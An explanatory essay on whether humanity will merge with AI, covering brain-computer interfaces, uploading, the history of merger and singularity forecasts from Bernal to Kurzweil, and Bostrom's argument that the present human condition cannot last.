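# Will humanity merge with AI? Human-machine integration and the argument that the status quo is unstable

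## What would it mean for humans and AI to merge?

The merger of humans and AI is the idea that human minds and machine systems will come to work as one. People who expect it disagree about what it would involve. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in his 2017 blog essay *The Merge* that people could plug electrodes into their brains or "all just become really close friends with a chatbot". A year earlier, according to The Nation (2026), he had told The New Yorker about a "full-on-crazy version" in which people upload their brains. These possibilities are very different, and an argument for one may not support the others.

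In Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a critic of the friendship version wrote of knowing people in intimate relationships with AI, but would not describe them as having merged with the machines. In Silicon Valley, "The Merge" usually means something closer to the electrode version. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* explains it as the notion that computers and brains will interlink, and reports that Merge Labs, a start-up Altman co-founded, has $252 million to pursue it. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the start-up's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence".

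A useful definition has to be narrower than Altman's. A merger is a lasting integration of a human mind with machine systems in which the two work as one thinker or agent. Several arrangements might fit this definition, and they differ in what they join, which part does the thinking, and whether anyone could reverse them.

### The forms a merger could take

In the loosest sense, merging with AI could mean relying on tools outside the body, such as a phone, a search engine, or an AI model that drafts letters and keeps notes on its user. People connect to these tools through their eyes, ears and fingers. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) uses the example of a calculator to show why this reliance normally doesn't change the person. A calculator gets a long multiplication right by doing the arithmetic for its owner, whose mathematical ability stays the same. The person and the machine each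 do part of the thinking, and the person can end the arrangement by putting the device down.

Some writers think external tools can go further than that. *Towards a Science Exocortex* (2024) argues that quick interaction through ordinary screens and keyboards may couple a researcher closely enough to a swarm of AI agents without an implant, because people already handle well-practised tools as if they were parts of the body. Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, proposes conditions under which tool use would become integration. The AI system and the user's thinking must adapt to each other, so that losing the system does more damage than switching to an equivalent would. Zhao suggests that this adaptation should last at least six months. The system must also perform the relevant mental function about as well as the person does, including on unfamiliar cases, and its output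 must feed into what the person does next. A friendship with a chatbot could in principle meet these conditions. By Zhao's own reckoning, most of the AI "skills" people now use to try to copy their own manner or a colleague's do not, because they are fixed descriptions that never adapt to anyone.

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. With a device that only reads, the brain does the thinking, and software estimates the user's intent from neural activity and turns it into commands for, say, a cursor or a robotic arm. In March 2026 China approved such a device, the NEO system, for people with paralysed limbs. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) calls it the first invasive BCI in the world to win approval for clinical use. OpenAI's Sam Altman may want only a device that reads. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman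 Bets on Mind-Reading Tech*, he told a press dinner that he "would definitely not sew something to my brain" and that he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond, perhaps "read-only".

Surgeons can remove an implant, but removal does not always return the person to their earlier state. Zhao and Lin discuss a woman known as Patient R, whose implant predicted her epileptic seizures and alerted her to take medication. It was removed against her wishes, which she described as losing "a part of me". A 2025 review, *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, found reports of confusion and anxiety after removal, and some studies also reported changes in identity.

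A two-way BCI stimulates brain tissue as well as recording from it. Erler and Müller describe these devices as still in research and development. The brain still does the thinking, but a machine can alter the conditions under which it thinks. In *When Two Become One*, Zohny and Savulescu (2024) imagine a woman whose partner stimulates her brain through a wearable device whenever she starts to question the relationship. The stimulation renews her attachment, which she takes to be her own feeling. The effects might outlast the stimulation, since it may also guide how the brain rewires itself.

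Gradually replacing brain tissue would be an even closer merger. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes the version that philosophers discuss most, in which tiny machines enter the brain and each attaches itself to one neuron, learns to reproduce its behaviour, and then replaces it. At the start, the brain does the thinking with a few artificial cells in it. Halfway through, tissue and machinery do it together, and by the end the machinery does all of it. No single step looks like the moment when the person leaves the biological brain. The process gets harder to reverse with each neuron lost, until no living tissue remains.

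Uploading reaches the same end point by copying. A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its thinking and behaviour. An upload is a mind that runs as one, so the computer does all the thinking. In the destructive version, technicians freeze the brain and scan it layer by layer, which is irreversible. In a nondestructive version, for which Chalmers sees no technology on the horizon, the original brain survives and the original person has nothing to undo. Their life continues as before while a second mind remembers being them, so it is hard to say that they have merged with anything.

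Groups of linked minds are hard to place on the same scale, because the link can be slight or total. Zohny and Savulescu describe the BrainNet experiment of 2019, in which two people could see a Tetris-like game and a third could not. Electrodes on the scalp picked up the first two people's decisions about rotating a block, which were sent over the internet and delivered to the third person's visual cortex by magnetic pulses. All three people took part in the thinking, and they could stop by taking off the equipment. Zohny and Savulescu place the "singular duo" at the far end, where two people's memories and intentions have blended into one psychology. Nobody has made a singular duo, and the nearest natural case is that of Krista and Tatiana Hogan, conjoined twins whose brains connect at the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and who can each report what the other's eyes see. Any machine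 in these cases only carries messages between people, whereas a merger with AI would require an AI system to take part in the group's thinking.

### Telling a merger from a tool

Zohny and Savulescu list factors for measuring how far two human minds have merged, and several also apply to a mind and a machine. Three are especially useful as tests: how fast and wide the connection is, whether the parts can separate, and who controls the joint decision.

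They also ask whether people see themselves as part of a merged mind, but users of implants and other BCIs report different experiences. *Embodiment and Estrangement* covers the first six people to try a seizure-predicting implant. Four gained a sense of control over their daily activities, and one of those four also felt fused with the device. *What is it like to use a BCI?*, an interview study by Kögel and colleagues, found similar variation. A user named Nicole said of a robotic arm that "it became my arm", while another, Neil, said that it usually felt like using a tool. If similar technology produces both reports, feeling united with a device is a poor guide to whether person and device have merged, although the feeling matters a great deal to the person who has it.

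The speed and width of the connection seem the easiest test to apply, but the test should measure the rate at which each side can use what the other sends. *Living Together* (2017) puts human communication at roughly 100 bits per second and a computer's at roughly a billion, a gap of ten million to one. (A bit is the information in one fair coin toss.) Much of the case for brain implants rests on closing that gap. But a high-capacity link does not necessarily carry much thought. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, draws on a survey of human tasks, including typing, in which people made choices at only about 10 bits per second. The wireless link of Neuralink's implant carries about a million bits per second, according to *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), and the raw recording behind it runs to about 200 million.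 The link's capacity is already a hundred thousand times the rate of the choices in that survey, though the first figure counts neural data and the second counts decisions. Jiang leaves open how far a better interface could raise the rate at which each side can use the other's signals.

A person separated from an AI may lose nothing, or may lose a skill or a sense of self. Separation may also be impossible because one part no longer exists without the other.

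Control is the test of a merger that people most easily misread. A merger requires the person and the machine to reach decisions together that neither could have reached alone, without either simply overruling the other. They have not merged if the person decides using information from the machine, which makes the machine a tool, or if the person complies with the machine's decisions, which puts the machine in charge.

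A phone fails on at least two of the three counts, and arguably on the third. It can show video, but its owner replies only as fast as they can type with their thumbs. The owner can also leave it in a drawer. Control is more debatable, since Altman complains in his essay that "our phones control us and tell us what to do when". Even if that is true, the phone would be an outside influence on the person, which is a reason for worry but would not make the two a single thinker.

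The cochlear implant is a more instructive case because it connects directly to the nervous system. A microphone picks up sound, a processor selects and arranges it, and electrodes stimulate the auditory nerve. The NIDCD, the US government's institute for research on deafness, counted about 736,900 implanted devices worldwide by December 2019. The connection bypasses the damaged ear but carries only sound, and only inward. The outer processor is easy to remove, and RWJBarnabas Health's *Frequently Asked Questions About Cochlear Implants* tells patients to take it off at night. However, the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, warns that the implant may destroy whatever hearing the ear had left. The wearer keeps full control, because their own brain recognises the sounds and makes all the decisions. An implant can therefore be permanent, surgical and wired to a nerve without joining a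 mind to another thinker, so its depth in the body is the wrong measure of whether human and machine have merged.

The tests are harder to apply to an upload. The mind runs on the machine, so there is no connection between them whose bandwidth could be measured. If the scan destroyed the brain, separation is impossible. Control is ambiguous, because the upload makes its own decisions in one sense, but whoever owns the computer could pause it. An upload is as close to a machine as a mind could get, which also makes it look more like a replacement than a partnership. Whether it counts as a merger depends on whether the human mind is still there, which philosophers dispute.

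### The three claims

The status quo means biologically unmodified humans continuing to live, and to direct their affairs, in broadly today's way. It allows for new medicines, faster computers and the several hundred thousand cochlear implants people have already received. One part of it could end without the other, since people might keep their present bodies but lose their say over events. Superintelligence is Nick Bostrom's term for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. The definition does not specify what the intellect runs on, so an enhanced human could in principle qualify.

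Writers on the merger tend to bundle three claims together: that the status quo will end, that a merger will follow, and that a merger is desirable. The first two are forecasts and the third is a value judgement, and each can be true while the others are false. Altman makes all three in his essay. He predicts superhuman AI unless humanity destroys itself first, says that the merge has already begun, and calls it "probably our best-case scenario". The policy writer Dean Ball also links them closely in *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He finds it hard to imagine people keeping their collective grasp on the world without new breakthroughs, and expects one of these to be an "accelerated fusion of man and machine".

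The status quo could end without a merger. Chalmers, in the 2010 paper from which *Mind Uploading* comes, lists four possibilities for humans in a world with AI far beyond them: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Only integration is a merger, but extinction would also end the status quo, as would inferiority if people no longer directed their own affairs. The change also doesn't have to come from AI. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) defines a "posthuman condition" by thresholds such as a population above a trillion or a life expectancy above 500 years, and says that reaching it need not involve modifying human nature. Bostrom calculates that people who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live about a thousand years on average, and they might still think with only their brains.

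A merger could also happen while the status quo carries on. Ten thousand volunteers with two-way implants might come to think jointly with AI systems, while billions of other people decline and go on running governments, firms and families much as before. This would confirm the prediction that humans will merge with AI, but not yet the prediction that the present human condition will end.

Whether a merger would be desirable is a separate question from both forecasts. Chalmers ranks the four options by how good they would be for us, and prefers integration because life as the inferiors of machines could lose much of its significance. That ranking could be correct even if AI progress stopped tomorrow and nobody ever built the technology. A merger could also happen without being good for us. *Cognition spaces* (2026) describes tightly integrated human-AI systems as both the most scalable kind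 and the most fragile, with particular dangers where the coupling stays strong and human control weakens. Competition might push people into such systems whether or not they were better off.

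## Who has predicted a merger, and how have the predictions fared?

People were predicting a merger with machines before the electronic computer existed. In 1929 the physicist J. D. Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, imagined people living in an ordinary body for sixty to a hundred and twenty years and then giving it up. Surgeons would move the brain into a short cylinder, keep fresh blood flowing through it, and wire its nerves to telescopes, radio receivers and mechanical hands. Nerve signals are electrical, so Bernal thought the same technique could connect one brain to another until several minds worked as one organism. He also expected synthetic parts to replace single brain cells without breaking the continuity of consciousness, much like the gradual replacement that philosophers still discuss.

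Bernal asked readers to treat the details as a fable and gave no date, but he thought that something like this had "about an even chance of occurring". He also considered the objection, still raised against implants, that responsive machines outside the body could supply all the control anyone needs. He replied that human physiology would sooner or later become the limiting factor, and that mechanised people would then have the advantage. He suspected that only some people would change. A class of scientists and technicians, perhaps ten per cent of the world's population, might mechanise themselves and move into space, while everyone else stayed on Earth in a "human zoo" without noticing. Such a split was hindered by science's need to recruit from the whole population and by scientists' loyalty to other people, but Bernal expected both obstacles to weaken.

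Humans still do almost all the thinking in Bernal's future. By 1960, programs could prove theorems and play chess. That year, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider hoped that brains and computers would soon work together very closely, through better programming languages and input and output equipment. When he recorded how he spent his working hours, he found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think: finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's figures into comparable form. A computer could do that work while people set the goals and judged the results. Since the person stays in charge, Licklider's symbiosis is closer to using a very good tool than to a merger.

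Licklider described symbiosis as an interim stage, conceding that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

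The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), predicted the opposite order, in which machines would catch up with people and people would then join them. He explained his timing in *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each updated ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to work out each update. Matching the retina would therefore take about a billion instructions per second. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume, so Moravec chose a compromise factor of 10,000 and estimated that matching the brain would take ten trillion instructions per second. Computing had been getting a thousand times cheaper every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty,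 or around 2029.

Moravec described the merger as a surgical operation and gave no date for it. A robot surgeon scans the top layer of the brain and writes a program that simulates it. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the simulation. Once the patient is satisfied that the two feel the same, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves down to the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer. Moravec wanted this because he found the alternative humiliating. He thought a very long life loses much of its point if people spend it listening to ultra-intelligent machines describe their discoveries in baby-talk.

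In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He used "singularity" for the point at which present models of the future stop working, because intelligent machines would design better machines ever faster. Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence could arise: a computer could achieve it alone, a large computer network could achieve it together with its users, biologists could improve the human brain, or people could become so closely connected to computers that the combination would count as superhuman. He called using machines to improve human thinking "intelligence amplification" and thought it very likely much easier than pure AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind.

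That judgement has held up poorly, and Vinge's own discussion of implants suggests why. He thought even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims, and that tapping the optic nerve might provide a million bits per second. But to do that, engineers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge number of electrodes precisely. Adding a fast connection on top of the brain's existing ones would be much harder. His best suggestion was to try it in animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the electrodes.

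### Kurzweil's dates and the law behind them

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has given the best-known dates. Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, traces his forecast of human-level AI by 2029 back to 1999. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil added a singularity around 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with AI. In September 2026, ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he still stood by his forecast, but the predicted gain was now a millionfold, a thousand times smaller. Neither figure can be checked, because there is no unit for measuring "effective intelligence".

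Kurzweil derives the dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that each generation of technology helps to build the next. In his contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he points out that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas later engineers used computers to work out much of the next design. Better tools produce larger improvements, so capability grows exponentially. If it doubles every *T* years, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) in *t* years. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, Kurzweil goes further and says that the rate of progress is itself doubling each decade, which would make progress in 2045 sixteen times as fast as in 2005.

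One of Bostrom's three criticisms of this reasoning in *The Future of Humanity* was that exponential trends might not continue for another four decades. Kurzweil answers that when one kind of hardware reaches its limits, another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. This has happened several times in computing, but that doesn't guarantee it will happen again.

Bostrom also objected that Kurzweil had picked fast-moving fields, and that economic growth would be a fairer index of technology as a whole because it weights each innovation by its economic importance. The world economy doubles about every 20 years, while Kurzweil's technologies typically double in a couple of years. Over the forty years from 2005 to 2045, something that doubles every two years grows about a millionfold, while something that doubles every twenty years grows fourfold.

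Finally, if progress were exponential, it would be vastly faster now than in the remote past, and Bostrom was not convinced that it is. He cited Vaclav Smil, a historian of technology, who considers the 1880s the most innovative decade in history.

The objection about hand-picked fields matters most for a merger. Human-level AI by 2029 could come from advances in computing alone, but a merger by 2045 also needs advances in neuroscience, surgery and very small machines that are safe inside a living brain. Kurzweil's law gives no good reason to expect these to advance as fast as computer chips have.

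### Did the date keep receding?

In a note to the same paper, Bostrom remarked that the expected arrival of the singularity had receded by roughly one year per year. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine" before 2000. Vinge's thirty-year forecast ran to 2023, and in 2005 Kurzweil expected the singularity by 2045. Between Good's forecast and Kurzweil's, made forty years apart, the predicted date slipped by forty-five years. Had that continued, forecasters in 2026 would expect the singularity in the late 2060s.

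Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November. They all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

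Bostrom's series also compared different events. Good and Vinge forecast superhuman intelligence, while Kurzweil's 2045 is the date of a merger. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is 2029, which is close to Moravec's and just inside Vinge's limit of 2030. By the end of the 1980s, then, the best-known forecast dates for machine intelligence had largely stopped moving further into the future. The agreement among Kurzweil, Moravec and Vinge is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three extrapolated the same improvement in computer hardware, and Vinge cited Moravec for it. Moravec also gave a later date in a 1995 article, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, where he expected robots to surpass people "in mind and body" in about fifty years, though that is a harder test than matching a human mind.

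Recent forecasts have also moved in both directions. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, treated 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, with a median estimate somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that by February 2026 progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. That spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved one member's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028.

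### Machine intelligence and human integration

The forecast by Lifland and colleagues cannot confirm earlier forecasts, but it relies mainly on an estimate of what is already happening. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for some 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take the central estimate to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given that less than a 4% chance by November. The feedback Good and Vinge described, in which machines help to make better machines, has apparently begun. If the new forecast is right, Kurzweil's date of 2029 may turn out to be slightly too late.

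Human-machine integration has not produced a comparable series of results. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil expects microscopic robots, or nanobots, to connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. The cloud would act as extra layers of the person's own brain. Nobody has put such a robot into a human brain, and the implants that doctors now use mostly help people with paralysis control outside devices. Kurzweil's deadline has not passed, so his prediction has not yet failed. But nanobots that can connect a person's neurons to a computer have no working predecessor, whereas someone predicting human-level AI can point to systems that already do much of what it would have to do.

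Kurzweil had earlier predicted in *Accelerating Intelligence* that by 2009 glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina, everyone would have fast wireless internet at all times, and visiting a website would mean entering a virtual world. He was much closer about wireless internet, which did spread widely, than about how it would connect to the body, since people mostly used it by looking at a screen in their hand.

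| Forecaster | Machine intelligence | Human integration |
|---|---|---|
| Bernal, 1929 | No forecast | Brains wired to machines and to each other, no date. Limited brain-machine links exist; permanently joined minds do not |
| Licklider, 1960 | Significant independent thinking around 1980, from an Air Force estimate. Far too early | Close partnership from about 1965. Arrived later, and in a form nearer to tool use |
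| Moravec, 1988–89 | Human equivalence in a personal computer by about 2029. AI broadly on course | Layer-by-layer transfer to a computer, no date. Not possible today |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. On course | Intimate interfaces as one route to it. Far behind AI |
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | Human-level AI by 2029. On course, possibly late | Nanobot links in the 2030s, merger by 2045. Not yet due, with no working precursor |

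### If AI is on time and the merger is not

Even if Kurzweil's predictions are right, sixteen years will separate human-level AI from the merger. If AI outperforms top experts by the end of 2027 and his merger still comes in 2045, the gap will be more than seventeen years. Throughout that time, people with ordinary brains would live alongside machines that could out-think them, the situation a merger was supposed to prevent. If people kept control of their affairs throughout, merging would look less necessary than its advocates suggest, but if they lost control early on, a merger in 2045 would come too late to help them keep it. Seventeen good years would show that the choice was less urgent than "merge or be left behind" implies, though they would not prove that the arrangement could last for centuries.

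The gap could also close quickly, because superhuman AI might solve the engineering problems that have held interfaces back. Vinge expected that, after the singularity, developments people had thought a million years away would likely happen within a century. That possibility is probably the best reason to keep taking 2045 seriously. But the forecast would then depend on machines that had already overtaken people to make the merger possible, whereas Licklider and Vinge had hoped that people and machines would merge as they developed side by side. Whether people could safely rely on those machines is a separate problem.

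In 2017, Altman wrote that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the merger between 2025 and 2075, but he used the same range for the year in which AI or a genetically enhanced species would surpass humans if no merger took place. AI surpassing humans in 2027 would therefore fall within the range even if nobody ever merged with it. At the time, he thought the merge would probably come sooner than most people expected, because computer hardware and the number of talented people working on AI were both growing exponentially. But in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "the merge happens slowly". If he is right about that, and Lifland and colleagues are right about AI, superhuman AI will arrive before most people have merged with it.

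## Why do some argue that the present human condition cannot last?

Supporters of the instability argument hold that the status quo cannot persist once sufficiently advanced technology is possible, however long that technology takes to arrive. A forecast that AI will surpass people in 2027, or that people will merge with it in 2045, can therefore be wrong by decades without undermining the argument. Bostrom develops the idea at length in *The Future of Humanity*, where he points out that distant events can be easier to predict than near ones. For example, nobody may know where a traveller will be an hour into her journey, yet it may be obvious that she will have arrived after five hours.

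Bostrom defines technology broadly enough to include language and double-entry bookkeeping as well as tractors. His "Technological Completion Conjecture" is that, unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Funding and luck may change the order of discovery, but a neglected technology becomes easier to develop as instruments and understanding improve, until it takes only a tiny effort. Having a capability doesn't mean using it. Bostrom also accepts that the conjecture could be false, because some technology might be physically possible but too hard to develop however long people tried, or people might never develop one that they could have built.

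### Four families of futures

Bostrom sorts the possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity.

Bostrom uses "extinction" to mean that humanity dies out within about 100,000 years without leaving any successor. He cites the philosopher John Leslie, who estimated a 30% chance that humanity will not survive the next five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave it no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century. Bostrom warns that such estimates may be too pessimistic overall, because people who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it.

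In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers without dying out or getting far above today's level. Bostrom thinks this would take an improbably well-tuned cause, strong enough that no civilisation ever overcame it but never so strong that it killed everyone. He also assumes that survivors would rebuild. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues are less confident of this in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019). Industry has developed independently only once, in Britain, and the most accessible fossil fuels and metal ores are already gone, although survivors could mine the ruins of cities for metal. They tentatively give comparable odds to industry returning and never returning after a collapse that destroyed it. If they are right, a world of farmers might last for a very long time, but few people today would consider that the status quo.

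In a plateau, civilisation could either stay close to its current level, which Bostrom calls the static view, or advance a good deal further and then level off before the human condition fundamentally changes.

The last family is posthumanity. Bostrom counts a condition as posthuman if it has at least one of these features:

- more than a trillion people
- a life expectancy of more than 500 years
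- mental abilities, in a large part of the population, more than two standard deviations above today's human maximum (on an IQ scale, 30 points beyond the cleverest person alive)
- almost complete control over what the senses take in, for most people and most of the time
- psychological suffering that has become rare
- any other change as large or as profound as one of these

Bostrom admits that the definition is vague and arbitrary. It is also very broad, since one feature is enough and the last item leaves the list open. This breadth makes the prediction that humanity will some day become posthuman more likely to be true, but less informative about what life would then be like.

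If recurrent collapse cannot go on indefinitely and a plateau is implausible, humanity will either die out or become posthuman. The argument therefore depends mostly on the case against a plateau.

### Why Bostrom finds a plateau implausible

Bostrom's first objection to the static view is that it implies a remarkable coincidence. People would have reached their final condition only recently, during what Vaclav Smil considers the fastest and deepest change in 5,000 years of recorded history.

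The static view would also break with long-established trends. In 2007, Bostrom calculated that if the world economy kept growing as it had over the previous half century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost fifty times richer by 2100. These figures depend heavily on the period he chose. In a shorter 2009 essay with the same title, he puts growth over the previous three decades at about 3% a year, which would multiply the world economy by about three and a half by 2050 and sixteen by 2100. Even a sixteenfold increase would be enormous, but wealth is not on his list of posthuman features. By his figures, world output per person rose about 860% during the twentieth century without making anyone posthuman, so growth is rather weak evidence that life will cross any of his thresholds for those features, though it is good evidence that life will change.

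Bostrom's third reason is better, because it concerns the thresholds directly. Scientists might learn to control ageing or the brain circuits responsible for wellbeing, and virtual environments could supply a growing share of people's experience. He asks anyone who doubts this whether they think such things are impossible or only far off, and whether they would still be out of reach in 200 years, or in 10,000.

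The second kind of plateau, in which technology advances further and then stops, needs an explanation. One possibility is that further advances are physically impossible. Bostrom rejects this because the laws of physics appear to permit posthuman ways of living and he sees no fundamental obstacle to the technologies that would produce them. By contrast, the astronomer Corbet (2025) proposes in *A Less Terrifying Universe?* that civilisations everywhere level off at a "mundane" stage, perhaps much more advanced than ours but without another leap comparable to harnessing electricity. This would help to explain why astronomers have found no trace of galaxy-spanning civilisations. Corbet also sees signs of slowing on Earth. Researchers have found that scientific papers and patents are becoming less disruptive, computer chips may be improving more slowly, and energy use per person in the United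 States has fallen since 1979.

The lack of any sign of alien civilisations is weak evidence for a plateau, because astronomers would also see nothing if civilisations were rare, short-lived or uninterested in expanding. Advanced civilisations might also be hard to detect. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) examined how Earth might look from space in a thousand years. In three of their ten scenarios, the planet's light would be indistinguishable from that of Earth before agriculture, despite extensive technology.

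A bigger problem is that Corbet's ceiling is too high to keep the human condition as it is. It rules out faster-than-light travel and structures that capture a star's whole energy output, but Bostrom's definition requires neither. A civilisation well under the ceiling could still extend lifespans to 500 years or end most suffering.

The other possible barrier is difficulty. Bostrom argues that if reaching a posthuman condition takes a long series of hard but feasible steps, people will get there eventually. Difficulty would stop them for good only if the task could not be broken into such steps. Every route would have to require enormously complex systems that tolerate no errors and that engineers could not develop by trial and error or assemble from separately tested parts.

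Bostrom considers several arguments that complexity could limit technological progress. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that safety features can make complex systems more dangerous, because each adds new ways for parts to interact unexpectedly. Hiring more security guards, for instance, increases the chance that one of them is working for the attackers. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thought software had run into a complexity barrier. Bostrom finds these arguments problematic, but his main reply is that barriers would have to block every route to changing the human condition, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. He also considers whether society might become too complex to manage, and answers that the necessary technologies may not require a more complex society than today's.

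This reply is convincing against a permanent barrier but much less so against a long delay. Bostrom himself notes, when discussing the singularity, that people make the easiest improvements first, so each later one may take more intelligence and labour. Progress could therefore become extremely slow even if every step were feasible. For anyone now alive, a delay of 10,000 years would be effectively permanent, though it would not count as a plateau in Bostrom's sense.

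Bostrom also doubts that humanity could renounce further technology everywhere and for good. Even if it did, people would not stay as they are. In the shorter essay, he observes that humans are not in evolutionary equilibrium, since people today have far fewer children than they could. If conditions stayed the same for many generations, natural selection would favour people with an aversion to contraception or a strong desire for large families. Culture could produce the same result sooner. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, averaged nine children per woman and kept growing although many members left. These changes would be slow, however, and would not bring humanity close to merging with AI.

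### How much depends on astronomical time?

Baum and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They divide possible futures into status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and astronomical trajectories, in the last of which civilisation expands into space. On a status quo trajectory, civilisation keeps roughly its current form into the distant future, and its important features remain "broadly recognizable to current observers". This definition allows for considerable change, including any of the United Nations population projections they cite for 2100, which range from about 9.5 to 13.5 billion people.

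Baum and colleagues admit that the definition is fuzzy, partly because continuing today's trends is different from preserving today's conditions. World population was growing at just over 1% a year when Bostrom wrote. At exactly 1%, it would pass a trillion in about 500 years, which would make the human condition posthuman by his definition. In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev calculated that energy use growing at 1% a year would equal the Sun's entire output after 3,200 years. Such trends would have to stop for the world to stay recognisable for that long.

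"Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" finds it unlikely that the status quo will persist, "especially in light of long-term astronomical processes". The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years. The frequency of past mass extinctions suggests that some catastrophe would probably end an unchanged civilisation long before then. Both points are sound, but they have almost no bearing on whether people should merge with machines, because a status quo that lasted 100 million years would satisfy nearly everyone who wants to preserve it.

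Over shorter periods, nature is a small part of the danger. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the natural risk of human extinction is below one in 870,000 per year, based on the record of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammals. At that rate, humanity would have about a 99% chance of surviving natural risks for the next 10,000 years. If the status quo is likely to end within that time, the cause has to be something people do.

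Baum and colleagues give only a few sentences to how soon the status quo might end. They think that rapid technological and social change makes a major transformation likely "relatively soon", and they cite agriculture and industrialisation as precedents, but they do not estimate a rate. They concede that they may be underestimating the status quo, which could last a long time if civilisation proved resilient and radical technologies proved elusive. However, they think people living inside a civilisation are at least as likely to overestimate its durability. Their conclusion that the status quo will not last is close to certain over a billion years, but over a thousand years it is a reasonable judgement supported by little except the speed of recent change.

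Haqq-Misra and colleagues make long stability easier to imagine. They listed broad possibilities for the economy, politics, society and technology, discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, and merged similar ones, leaving ten scenarios. Civilisation is stable with zero growth in three of them, has collapsed into a stable state in two, alternates between growth and collapse in one, and is still growing in four. As many as nine of the ten could last much longer than a thousand years.

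These scenarios show that a stable future is coherent, but not that it is likely. Haqq-Misra and colleagues assign no probabilities and deliberately leave out human extinction. A follow-up, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025), acknowledges that the scenarios also assume humanity has not split into separate species, and suggests extending them to 10,000 or 100,000 years. A stable world also need not resemble today's. Some of the stable worlds in these scenarios no longer have scarcity, and others have most of their technology away from Earth.

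### The mathematics of lasting

Suppose humanity has the same chance, *h*, of leaving the present human condition each year, by any route. The chance of still being in it after *T* years is then (1 − *h*)^*T*. If *h* is 0.1%, that chance is about 37% after 1,000 years and 0.005% after 10,000. For any constant *h* above zero, it eventually approaches zero, which is why the instability argument can seem irresistible.

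But the hazard might not stay constant. If the chance of leaving were 10% in the first century and then halved every century, the present condition would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever. The chances for all future centuries would add up to only 20%, and most of the danger would come early. Bostrom recognises this when he writes that a pattern of recurrent collapse will eventually break with probability one unless the chance of a breakout falls towards zero fast enough.

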